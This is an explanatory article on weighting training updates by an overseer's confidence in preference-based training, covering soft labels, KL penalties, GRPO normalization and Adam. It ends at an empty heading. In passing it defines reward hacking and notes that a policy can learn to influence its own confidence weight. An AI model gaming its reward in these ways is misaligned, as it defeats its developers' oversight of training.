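# Should an Overseer's Confidence Set How Strongly a Model Is Trained?

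## What is an overseer's confidence?

Developers train AI models partly on judgments of quality. A person or another AI system compares two outputs and picks the better one, and training then makes outputs like the winner more likely. The *overseer* is the source of these judgments, which can be a human rater, a scoring model, an AI judge, or some combination. The model being trained is called the *policy*. An overseer's *confidence* is the probability, stated or inferred, that its judgment is right. Overseers are much surer of some judgments than of others, but most training methods ignore the difference. Whether a doubtful judgment should change the policy less than a confident one is still unsettled.

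Suppose a rater reads two answers to a question about a rental contract and picks answer A over answer B. If asked how sure she was, she would say 60%. In the next pair, one answer gets a simple sum wrong, and she would be 99% sure of her pick. Ordinary training records her picks but not how sure she was, so it gives both picks the same weight when training the policy.

Researchers have found doubt on this scale. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like chatbot answers that draw on stored facts about them. Three days after making their first choices, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing those choices. They picked the same side again in 17 of the 29 cases (58.6%) where they had first called one answer "slightly better", and in 34 of the 46 (73.9%) where they had called one "much better". With so few cases, the difference between the two rates could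 be due to chance, but both are far below 99%. A repeat rate understates the confidence behind a single choice, because both the first choice and the repeat can vary. If the two choices were independent draws, and ignoring ties, 58.6% agreement would mean that the rater favours one side about 71% of the time.

### From a pick to a change in the model

The usual way to turn picks into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score, the reward, and makes the chance of picking A over B depend only on the gap between the two rewards:

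$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function, σ, converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 0.41 gives 60%, and a gap of 4.6 gives 99%. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the difference in Elo points between two players used to estimate the odds of the game.

A *reward model* is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one score per answer. Developers fit it to the picks by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in textbook form. Differentiating that loss shows how hard a single pick pushes on the gap: the push equals 1 − p, where p is the probability the reward model currently gives to the pick. So the push depends on where the reward model stands and not at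 all on how sure the rater was. In the rental case it carries on past the gap of 0.41 that would match her 60%. (A *soft label*, a target of 0.6 in place of a hard 1, would stop it there.)

Reinforcement learning comes next. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, developers subtract a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving the policy away from its starting point:

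$$\text{total reward} = r(x,y) - \lambda \, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π is the policy, π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before this stage, and the KL divergence measures how much their output probabilities differ. Without some limit on this difference, the policy tends towards reward hacking, which means raising its score without doing the task better.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the picks. It takes the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the frozen copy's, multiplies it by a constant β, and uses the result as the answer's reward in the Bradley–Terry loss. Lambert notes that DPO gives every pair equal weight. The size of each update still varies, but it depends on how badly the policy currently ranks the pair, not on the rater's confidence. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari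 and colleagues, 2026) points out that using a single β for the whole dataset amounts to assuming that every rater was equally decisive about every pair, because β sets how sharply choices respond to a difference in reward.

In AI feedback, a language model replaces the human rater, sometimes with a list of written principles to apply. A large part of the appeal is price, since Lambert estimates that one preference judgment costs a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from a frontier model. The rest of the pipeline stays the same, so it still doesn't account for how unsure the rater is.

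### Trust, certainty and reliability

"Confidence" has several meanings in this literature, and *Learning with Confidence* (Richardson, 2025) distinguishes three of them. Learner's confidence is the learner's trust in a piece of incoming information, meaning how far the learner lets that information change its beliefs. Internal confidence is the certainty already in a set of beliefs, about one statement or overall. Statistical confidence is the measured reliability of a source, based on its track record or a model of its errors.

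All three appear in the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy sensors. The filter holds an estimate with variance σ² (its internal uncertainty; the symbol has nothing to do with the sigmoid), takes a reading from a sensor with noise variance r² (the sensor's unreliability), and moves the estimate a fraction K of the way towards the reading (its trust). The best choice is

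$$K = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + r^2}$$

Suppose the estimate of a room's temperature is 20 degrees with variance 4, and the sensor reads 26. If the sensor's variance is also 4, K is a half and the estimate moves to 23. With a poorer sensor, of variance 12, K drops to a quarter and the estimate moves only to 21.5. But if the starting estimate is also less certain, with variance 36, K rises to three quarters and the estimate correctly moves to 24.5, even though the sensor is still poor.

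In training, the rater's 60% corresponds to the sensor's noise, and the size of the update corresponds to K. In the filter, K need not be equal or proportional to the source's reliability, because it also depends on how much the learner already knows. An overseer's confidence is a measure of certainty when the judge reports it and of reliability when someone calculates it from past verdicts. Both differ from trust, which concerns how strongly to train on the verdict.

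Trust need not match accuracy either. Richardson gives the example of a classifier that screens job applications. Its developers want it to be less discriminatory than the people who used to do the screening. The data on past hiring decisions may be a perfectly accurate record of what the firm did, but the developers should still give it little trust.

He also observes that ordinary training already sets how much each label is trusted. One training step adjusts a network's weights so that an example's label becomes somewhat more probable. That is a low-trust update, and a developer who picks a learning rate (the size of the adjustment) has picked a default level of trust for every example. Each further pass over an example adds more trust, from none at zero passes up to the limit of endless passes, which would make a large enough network completely certain of the label. An example that appears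 twice in the dataset is trained on twice as much, whether or not anyone intended it.

Trust of this kind compounds. If one step covers a fraction s of the distance and the next covers s′ of what remains, together they cover s + s′ − ss′. Giving doubtful picks a smaller weight therefore reduces their effect much less than it seems to if the run is long and no other data counteract them. Suppose a model is trained on one pick alone, and each pass covers a tenth of the remaining distance. Fifty passes cover more than 99% of the original distance. At half strength, a twentieth per pass, they still cover 92%.

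### Confidence and preference strength

A rater can be sure that one output is better and still think the difference hardly matters. If two outputs differ by one spelling mistake, the rater can easily tell which is better, but the difference is tiny. If they recommend different doses of a drug, one may be far worse without the rater knowing which. *Preference strength* is how much better one output is than the other, which *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) defines as the difference in utility between the two. A simple choice between two outputs records only which one the rater preferred.

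The Bradley–Terry formula treats the strength of a preference and confidence in it as the same thing. It depends only on the reward gap, so a larger gap means a more reliable preference, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out. Conversely, a more reliable preference produces a larger fitted gap. If raters catch the spelling mistake 99 times in 100, the fitted gap is 4.6, the same as for a dangerous error that raters catch equally often. This is a problem when a system has to weigh outcomes against each other. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of choosing between a risky action, which is usually good but occasionally catastrophic, and a safe one that is always mediocre. To make that choice, the system needs to know how strongly people prefer one outcome to another, not just which one they prefer.

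Psychologists have found the same separation in everyday choice. Lee and Coricelli (2020), in *An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making*, argued that a choice is hard when the options are close in value and also when the person is unsure what each option is worth. They reported that this uncertainty affected both people's confidence and the consistency of their choices. A later study of choices among three options, *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets*, confirmed only part of this. Confidence rose with the gap in value and, just significantly (p = 0.047), with certainty about the values, but consistency showed no relation to certainty. This is thin evidence that people can feel surer without choosing more consistently, which would be a problem for training on how sure people feel.

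### Doubt that checking would settle

The rater of the rental contract may be only 60% confident because she does not know the law. An hour reading the statute would settle the matter, and so could a lawyer. Or she may know everything relevant and hesitate because A is blunt, B is gentle, and sensible people prefer different tones, which more checking would not resolve. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses, preference labels are not ground truth like the answer to a sum, and two raters can disagree without either having made a mistake. *Escalation*, which means sending a doubtful case to a better or more expensive overseer, therefore helps with the legal question but not with the question of tone. In matters of taste, "the probability that the verdict is right" also needs an interpretation, and the most natural one is probably the share of users who would agree with the verdict.

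Raters' choices alone do not show whether individual raters are unsure or the group disagrees. A 60/40 split may come from a hundred raters who each lean slightly towards A, or from sixty who firmly want A and forty who firmly want B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, cites a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying the mix of rater types requires rankings of three or more answers, because pairwise choices are not enough. In a simple case like this one, asking the same raters again helps, since those with firm preferences will repeat their choices while those with slight ones will sometimes switch.

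*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses sixty years of behavioral research to make finer distinctions. Some ratings have no preference behind them, because people answer questions to be cooperative, and developers should drop these ratings or give them less weight. Other ratings reflect preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. These call for better questions and some caution, though if a rater picks A in 75% of contexts, the paper treats that as a weak preference that a developer can defensibly train on. The question itself can also be at fault. "Helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each rater can be perfectly consistent, so asking twice won't reveal the problem, and developers need to ask a clearer question. Only genuine differences in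 values call for methods that represent several views.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency also leaned systematically in particular directions, so more ratings of the same kind would not have averaged it out.

### Where the number comes from

The easiest place to get an overseer's confidence is the rating form. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so the rater has to favor one answer. Developers usually reduce these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Raters use the scales to record how much better one answer is, so treating the ratings as confidence assumes that raters are more confident when their preference is stronger. The retest figures in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* are loosely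 consistent with that assumption.

Confidence can also come from agreement among several raters who judge the same pair, measured as the share who chose the more popular response. Low agreement can mean that the raters don't know which response is better or that their tastes differ, and the share doesn't distinguish the two. Response time can be another hint, since quick answers tend to go with strong preferences. But some people are slower than others, so Kaufmann and colleagues compare times only within similar groups of judgments, such as those from one rater.

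A developer has more ways to measure an AI judge's confidence. A language model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) from a probability distribution, so a developer can ask the judge to answer "A" or "B" and read off the two probabilities. Early AI feedback could work this way. Lambert observes that judges now more commonly write out their reasoning before they choose. By then, the reasoning may have almost determined the final token, even if the question was open at the start. A developer can also ask the judge to state its confidence as a percentage. This takes only one more line in the prompt, but the answer is only as good as the judge's self-knowledge. The developer must separately measure the judge's *calibration*, which is whether verdicts given at 60% confidence turn out right 60% of the time.

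An overseer's confidence can be measured without self-report by running the judge repeatedly and counting its votes. If it votes for A in seven of ten runs, its confidence in A is 70%. But to make ratings more consistent, many developers set the judge's sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. The ten runs then produce nearly the same vote each time, so a close call looks unanimous.

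The last source is the spread in scores across several reward models that developers train on different samples of the data. Where the scores diverge, the data are not enough to determine the right score. Spread reflects this kind of ignorance, but it can entirely miss disagreement among people. If the reward models were trained on thousands of pairs that split the public 60/40, they may all predict 60% and show no spread.

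All of these numbers are least reliable when the overseer makes a *systematic error*, a mistake that recurs in the same kind of case. As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human data as "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic preference data as "low-noise and high-bias". Noise shows up as disagreement, but a judge that always favours the longer answer will pick the same one ten times out of ten, so its consistency doesn't reveal the bias.

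### Doubt in an early system

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled learning from human comparisons up to deep reinforcement learning, and their system already handled doubt in several ways. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games and took three to five seconds over the average pair. They could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. When a rater preferred one clip, the system put the whole training target on it. When a rater called the clips equal, it split the target evenly, which pulls the two predicted rewards together. It left incomparable pairs out of the dataset, an early case of *abstention*. A rater who had to give a percentage might say 50% both for a tie and for an incomparable pair, and the data would then not show whether the rater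 had judged the clips equal or had been unable to judge them.

The system also allowed for human error. Under the plain Bradley–Terry formula, the chance of a wrong pick approaches zero as the reward gap grows, but people make mistakes even on obvious pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that every answer, on hard and easy pairs alike, had a 10% chance of being random, which caps the predicted probability of any pick at 95%.

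Christiano and colleagues used disagreement among reward predictors to choose which pairs of clips to show raters. They trained three predictors on resampled data, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and sent raters the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Raters who preferred one clip could not record how sure they were, and every such choice trained the predictors at full strength.

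## How can a doubtful judgment be made to count for less?

The rater of the rental contract was 60% sure that answer A was better. A developer can limit the effect of her verdict in five main ways. *Confidence weighting* multiplies the training update by a factor that rises with confidence, which changes how fast the policy learns the verdict. A soft label of 0.6 changes where the learning stops. Abstention removes the pair from training. A *pessimistic reward* lowers an answer's score in proportion to the overseer's uncertainty about it, which can reverse the direction of training. A KL penalty, or stopping the run early, limits how far the policy moves in total, however sure the overseer was of any one verdict.

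### Slower learning or a nearer stopping point

Weighting and soft labels are easy to confuse because they start out identical. A common weight for a verdict of confidence p is 2p − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for certainty; Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, use it with a small language model as the rater. At 60% confidence the weight is 0.2. Under the Bradley–Terry loss a hard label pushes on the reward gap g with force 1 − σ(g), so the two devices give

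$$\text{weighted hard label: } 0.2\,(1-\sigma(g)) \qquad\qquad \text{soft label: } 0.6-\sigma(g)$$

| Reward gap | Predicted chance of A | Hard label, full weight | Hard label, weight 0.2 | Soft label of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.405 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 | 0.024 | −0.28 |

At a gap of zero, the two pushes are equal whatever the rater's confidence, since half of 2p − 1 is p − ½. At a gap of 0.405, which matches the rater's 60%, the soft label stops pushing, while the weighted label still pushes at 0.08. At a gap of 2, the soft label pushes the reward model quite hard to narrow the gap, while the weighted label still pushes it gently to widen the gap.

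A lower weight makes each push smaller, but the pushes still add up. Suppose that this pair is the only training data and that each step moves the gap by a tenth of the push. A hard label at full weight needs about 9 steps to reach a gap of 0.405, 84 to reach 2, and 1,030 to reach 4.6, where the predicted chance of A is 99%. At a weight of 0.2, reaching each gap takes five times as many steps (45, 420 and 5,150), but the gap goes through the same values and has no stopping point. The weight matters because training ends. After 84 steps, the predicted chance of A is 88% at full weight and 67% at a weight of 0.2.

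When verdicts conflict, as they do in real datasets, a weight also changes where training settles. Suppose one verdict favours the blunt answer at 60% confidence, another favours the gentle answer at 90%, and the reward model cannot distinguish the two cases. With full-weight hard labels, it settles at 50% for the blunt answer. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8 it settles at 20%, and with soft labels at 35%, the average of the two stated probabilities (60% and 10%). Weighting therefore gives the surer verdict more influence than soft labels do.

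Weighting and soft labels also treat a verdict of exactly 50% differently. A weight of zero keeps the pair from affecting the reward model, whereas a soft label of 0.5 trains the model to give both responses the same reward. Equal rewards suit a tie, but not a pair that the rater couldn't compare.

### The two devices on real text

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compared hard labels, soft labels and a form of weighting in DPO. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, and the rater was the larger PaLM 2-L. The researchers measured the rater's confidence by the probabilities it gave to its two possible verdicts, averaged over both orders of presentation. Most of these confidences fell between 95% and 100% in the standard datasets, leaving few doubtful judgments to study, so the researchers built new pairs of more evenly matched answers,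 many with confidences between 70% and 90%.

Their weighted method, GDPO, multiplies the reward gap *inside* the sigmoid by 2p − 1, so the push becomes (2p − 1)(1 − σ((2p − 1)g)). For a doubtful pair, this push starts small but shrinks only slowly as the gap grows. For the rental pair, it starts at 0.10, as it does under the other methods, but at a gap of 2 it is still 0.08, more than three times the push under plain weighting.

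The researchers compared each trained policy's plans with GPT-4's on a dataset of everyday plans, such as the steps for going to see a film. The policy trained on hard labels won 66.2% of comparisons, the one trained on soft labels 35.7%, and the GDPO policy 72.4%. Against PaLM 2-L's own plans, the win rates were closer together, at 83.2%, 76.0% and 85.5% in the same order. PaLM 2-L also judged all these comparisons, so the results measure how well each policy's plans matched the preferences of the model that had labelled its training data, and don't show whether people would agree.

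The soft-label policy did badly at writing plans even though it was the best of the three, on average, at predicting the rater's verdicts. The hard-label policy's accuracy at predicting verdicts fell from 94.0% on familiar kinds of pairs to 61.6% and 66.3% on pairs that included answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The paper attributes the soft-label policy's mixed results to a mismatch between modelling preferences and generating text. A policy that always writes its most probable answer needs to rank the best answer first, and accurate probabilities for lower-ranked answers do not help it.

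In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, the training data had one of its two peaks among low-reward actions. Soft labels recovered the preferences accurately, but the rewards they produced were too mild to overcome that peak, so the resulting policy still favoured poor actions. Hard labels and GDPO exaggerated the rewards and moved the policy to good actions. Multiplying the soft-label rewards by a constant would have done the same, so part of the soft labels' disadvantage may come from the scale of the rewards, which a developer could tune.

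Whether soft labels beat hard ones can also depend on the loss. IPO, a relative of DPO, trains toward a fixed gap between the two answers, whereas DPO widens the gap without limit. The soft-label version of IPO multiplies the *target* by 2p − 1, so a 60% judgment gets a fifth of the usual target gap. The weighted version keeps the full target and multiplies the *loss* by (2p − 1)². On a dataset about harmlessness, hard targets won 80.4% of comparisons with PaLM 2-L, soft targets 81.9% and weighted ones 87.2%. Soft labels beat hard ones here but lost to them under DPO, while weighting came first with both losses on all six datasets.

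### Leaving out, marking down and holding back

Abstention gives each pair a weight of either 0 or 1. A 70% cutoff drops the rental pair but lets a pair at 71% train the policy at full strength. The doubtful pairs are also unlikely to be a random sample of the data. If raters are mostly unsure about tenancy law, a cutoff removes most of the tenancy questions, and the policy's answers on tenancy will depend on what it learned from other subjects.

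A pessimistic reward subtracts from each answer's score the uncertainty in that score. Suppose a reward model gives answer A 2.0 and answer B 1.5, but A is unusual, and its score could easily be off by 1.5, while B's could be off by only 0.2. Subtracting the uncertainty leaves A with 0.5 and B with 1.3, so training now favours B. Pessimism can therefore reverse the direction of training from the first step, whereas a soft label reverses it only once the model has gone past the target. The reversal comes from doubt about one answer, which a single confidence for the whole pair cannot represent.

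The KL penalty takes no account of confidence, but it determines what a given reward gap does to the policy. Lambert derives the policy that maximises reward minus the penalty:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\lambda}$$

Suppose the reward model has learned the correct gap of 0.405 from a soft label, and the starting policy was equally likely to write A or B. With λ = 1, the best policy writes A in 60% of the cases where it writes one of the two. With λ = 0.1, the odds become e^4.05, or about 57 to 1, and it writes A in 98% of those cases. The same arithmetic applies to DPO, with β in place of λ. So even if an accurate soft label makes the reward reflect the doubt, the policy can still choose A almost every time.

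The formula also shows that weighting a single verdict can change the best policy if the weight applies to the reward but not the penalty. If the developer multiplies the reward by 0.2 and leaves the penalty as it was, this has the same effect as making the penalty five times larger for that prompt. At λ = 0.1, the odds for A fall from 57:1 to about 2.25:1. If the developer multiplies the whole objective by 0.2, including the penalty, the best policy stays the same and only the speed of training changes.

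Lambert notes that most modern implementations keep the penalty coefficient λ fixed, whereas early ones often adjusted it during the run to hold the policy at a chosen distance from its start. Adjusting λ this way would undo a uniform cut in rewards. The cut would make the policy move less, the controller would lower λ in response, and the policy would end up at the same distance as before.

Some developers now use no penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. A rule-based checker, which compares a final answer with the known solution, doesn't need the policy to stay near such text. Dropping the penalty also saves memory and computation. The accuracy argument fails for a fallible judge, so a developer who adopts a training recipe from mathematics but replaces the checker with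 a judge has also removed one of the five devices.

### How GRPO cancels a weight

A developer can choose a device, implement it correctly and still see no effect, because later steps in training rescale the numbers. The clearest case is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method of reinforcement learning for language models. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, and the overseer gives each one a reward R. GRPO then turns the rewards into *advantages*, which set how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each answer:

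$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The denominator is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how spread out they are. For example, a judge might score two groups of four answers. It can hardly tell the answers in the first group apart and gives them 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48. It finds clear differences in the second group and gives those answers 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1.

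| Rewards | GRPO | Mean subtracted, no division | Division by the spread of both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52, 0.50, 0.50, 0.48 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | +0.02, 0, 0, −0.02 | +0.10, 0, 0, −0.10 |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | +0.40, 0, 0, −0.40 | +2.00, 0, 0, −2.00 |

GRPO gives both groups the same advantages. Subtracting the mean cancels anything the developer adds to every reward in a group, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels anything the developer multiplies them all by. A confidence weight applied to all of a prompt's rewards therefore has no effect, and neither does a pessimistic deduction if the judge is equally unsure about every answer. The advantages depend only on the relative differences between rewards in the group, so a deduction can still change them if it is larger for some answers than for others.

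Applying the weight after GRPO divides by the standard deviation fixes this. Multiplying the advantages by 0.2 then gives +0.28, 0, 0 and −0.28, and no later step in GRPO scales them back up. This is safe enough when all answers to a prompt share one weight, but riskier when each answer affects its own weight, because the policy can learn to influence the weight.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two answers per prompt, GRPO's division by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. If a judge's probabilities are used as rewards, 51% and 49% produce the same advantages, +1 and −1, as 99% and 1%.

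*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) reports the same cancellation for a coefficient unrelated to confidence. The goal was to make a reasoning model's correct answers shorter, and the coefficient, α, set how strongly length was penalized. If the rewards of the correct answers are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the shortest one gets an advantage of √3 (about 1.73) after normalization, whatever the value of α. When the researchers trained with division by the standard deviation, answers quickly became shorter but accuracy also fell, and they left the division out of their method.

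Many GRPO runs use a checker that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out how large the update is in that case. If k of G answers are right, GRPO moves the policy towards the right answers and away from the wrong ones with a strength equal to the group's standard deviation, √(k(G − k))/G. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, the strength would be the square of that number. For eight answers, an even split gives 0.50 with the division and 0.25 without it, and a single right answer gives 0.33 and 0.11.

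Suppose a judge replaces the checker, is 60% sure of each verdict, and gives 0.6 to the answers it thinks right and 0.4 to the rest. When it thinks half the answers are right, the update without division shrinks from 0.25 to 0.05, while the update with division stays at 0.50.

DAPO, another variant, discards every group whose rewards are all the same. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be discarded on a large set of mathematics problems. This filter takes no account of doubt, though it resembles abstention. It drops a group of eight answers that a perfect checker has marked correct, since there is no contrast to learn from, but keeps a group whose rewards differ by 0.02 because of a judge's noise. If the recipe also divides by the standard deviation, that noise trains the policy at full strength.

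### What the cancellation costs

With a learned judge, small differences in reward are usually less trustworthy than large ones, so treating a hesitant group like a decisive one can do harm. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of agent training, proves that under GRPO's division the minimum error in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. The first group in the table has 1/400 the variance of the second, so with the same underlying noise its minimum error would be 400 times larger.

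*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the effect of removing the division on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model trained with a Bradley–Terry reward model. Without the division, the model's win rate rose from 57.0% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval, where another AI model compares answers, and from 61.1% to 68.1% in creative writing on a second benchmark. The division made little difference on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. The paper's explanation is that each reward is a true value plus noise. When the true values in a group are close together, most of the spread is noise, and the division magnifies it to the size of a real difference.

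Averages over human opinions are vulnerable too. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to recommend films, books and music using replies to requests on Reddit. One natural reward for a title is the share of repliers who named it, which is a kind of confidence. But if only one of eight generated lists contains a title that anyone named, GRPO gives that title an advantage of about 2.6 whether all 40 repliers named it or only one did. In one run with this reward, the policy's KL divergence from its starting point rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Li and colleagues describe this as a worst case, since a run on another model with controls on list length went normally. They settled on a reward of 1 for any title that at least one person had named, which trains stably because it no longer depends on how many people agreed.

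The damage can be worse in long tasks where an agent seldom succeeds. Developers often add small rewards to guide the agent along the way. In a group where every attempt has failed, only these rewards vary, and the division scales them up to full size. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found that the division alone determined whether training was catastrophic or benign in this setting. Skipping groups where every attempt failed helped only partly.

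One simple option is to remove the division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposed this in a variant called Dr. GRPO because the division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, a reason unrelated to doubtful judges. Another option is to divide by the spread of the whole batch of prompts, as in the last column of the table. This keeps the advantages at a convenient size and preserves the differences between groups.

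Neither option seems to hurt performance much. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared all three treatments on an 8-billion-parameter model learning mathematics and found similar performance. It adopted division by the batch, which was marginally better. Li and colleagues found that division by the group helped their 2-billion-parameter recommender, so avoiding it can hurt performance in some settings. But division by the group defeats the purpose if a developer wants the size of a judge's rewards to reflect its confidence, and the evidence from noisy rewards also counts against it.

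### What the optimizer leaves

Even if a weight survives GRPO, it can be canceled by the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients (the pushes on each of the model's parameters) into actual changes. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps a running average of each parameter's recent gradients and another of their squares. It moves the parameter by the first average divided by the square root of the second. If a developer multiplies every gradient by 0.2, the numerator and denominator both shrink to a fifth, so the step stays the same. *Adam* (2014), which introduced the method, lists this among the method's advantages.

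If raters are 60% sure of every pair in a dataset and the developer gives every pair a weight of 0.2, Adam trains the policy about as strongly as it would without weights. To train less on a dataset that is doubtful throughout, the developer has to take fewer steps or lower the learning rate, which is applied after Adam rescales the gradient. A soft label keeps its effect because a gradient of zero is still zero after rescaling. A weight on the reward alone also keeps its effect when the loss includes a KL penalty, because it changes the balance between the reward and the penalty.

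The cancellation is not quite exact, because Adam adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?* (2026) shows that the invariance is perfect only without this constant. Adam also takes time to cancel a change in the weights. *Why β₁ = β₂ Is Dynamically Special in Adam* (2026) traces this delay to Adam's two running averages, which cover different spans. At common settings, the average of the gradients covers roughly the last 10 steps, and the average of their squares roughly the last 1,000. If a judge becomes less sure midway through a run and all the weights drop from 1 to 0.2, the first average falls almost at once and the second lags behind. If the gradients are otherwise steady, the updates shrink to nearly a fifth of their size, then grow back over several thousand steps. In a short run, that delay could preserve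 most of the intended effect.

Adam removes the average level of the weights but preserves more of the differences between examples. If the surest pairs have a weight of 0.98 and the most doubtful 0.2, the ratio of about five to one remains, at least for parameters that both kinds of pair affect. A parameter that only doubtful pairs affect would get steps of nearly full size, because Adam rescales each parameter separately. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports measurements from forecasting, with three data sources whose gradients differed greatly in size. Adam did not change which source dominated. The model learned the source with the largest gradients to a set accuracy in about 10 steps and the next in about 20. It reached the same accuracy on the source with the smallest gradients, but took about 105 steps.

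## Does statistics say that doubtful feedback should push less?

Confidence weights can still affect training after the optimizer is applied, but whether they should is less obvious. The same line of algebra gives a good statistical reason to weight the 60% rental verdict less than a surer one, and an equally good reason to weight it more.

Let t be +1 if answer A really is better and −1 if B is. An overseer reports a label y, which equals t with probability c and is the opposite of t otherwise. For a given truth, the label averages

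$$E[y \mid t] = c\,t + (1-c)(-t) = (2c-1)\,t$$

At c = 0.6, the average label is only a fifth of the true value t, because the wrong labels cancel most of the right ones. The same factor applies when a learner infers t from y. If the learner had no earlier reason to favour either answer, its expected value for t after seeing y should be (2c − 1)y.

A learner that maximises expected reward multiplies each label by 2c − 1, which can be called discounting. A learner whose labels must average out to the truth divides by 2c − 1 instead, which undoes the shrinkage and can be called correcting. If several independent raters vote on one question, the best way to combine their votes is to add their log-odds, which gives each vote a weight of log(c/(1 − c)).

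| Rule | Weight at c = 0.9 | Weight at c = 0.6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting: multiply by 2c − 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 to 1 for the sure label |
| Correcting: divide by 2c − 1 | 1.25 | 5 | 4 to 1 for the doubtful label |
| Voting: log-odds | 2.20 | 0.41 | 5.4 to 1 for the sure label |

### What each rule is good for

Giving doubtful feedback less weight makes sense when deciding about a single case. If the policy can move only a limited distance, moving it towards a verdict that is 90% likely to be correct gains four times as much on average as moving it equally far towards one that is 60% likely to be correct.

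Correcting suits an estimate built from many labels. Natarajan and colleagues worked out a version for classification in 2013, and Chowdhury and colleagues carried it over to DPO in 2024 as robust DPO. If ℓ(y) is the ordinary loss for a label and ℓ(−y) the loss for its opposite, the corrected loss is

$$\tilde{\ell}(y) = \frac{c\,\ell(y) - (1-c)\,\ell(-y)}{2c-1}$$

Averaged over right and wrong labels, the corrected loss exactly equals the loss on the true label, but individual updates can be much larger. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, with equal rewards at the start, a hard label pushes on the reward gap with a force of 0.5, a corrected 90% label with 0.625, and a corrected 60% label with 2.5. The push from the 60% label never falls below 2, however wide the gap becomes. Labels in the other direction are supposed to counter this push, but if only one rater judged a pair and no similar pairs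 supply opposing labels, nothing stops the gap from growing.

Robust DPO also requires the noise rate in advance, as *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes, and it uses one rate for the whole dataset. In reinforcement learning, where rewards enter the update linearly, correcting for a single rate does little more than rescale the update. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes one such correction as effectively a change in learning rate. The three rules really conflict only when confidence varies from label to label.

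Cao and colleagues' own method is a form of voting in which the prediction of the model being trained also counts as a vote. Suppose the model gives A an 80% chance of being better and a rater picks B. If that rater is right 60% of the time, the odds on B are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, which is a 27% chance. If the rater is right 90% of the time, the chance is 69%. The method uses these probabilities as soft labels, so the less reliable rater's choice of B becomes a target that favours A. It estimates each rater's reliability during training from how often the rater's labels match the model's predictions. Cao and colleagues report gains of up to 7.0 points in win rate on AlpacaEval 2. But their proof that the method recovers the raters' true reliability assumes a perfectly calibrated model. If the model were confidently wrong, the method would underestimate the reliability of the raters who were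 right.

Weighting votes by log-odds also assumes that raters' errors are independent. Under that assumption, six raters who are each 60% accurate and agree outweigh one 90% accurate rater who disagrees. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, cites a finding that nine frontier AI judges were worth only about two independent votes because their errors coincided.

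### How the Kalman gain reconciles them

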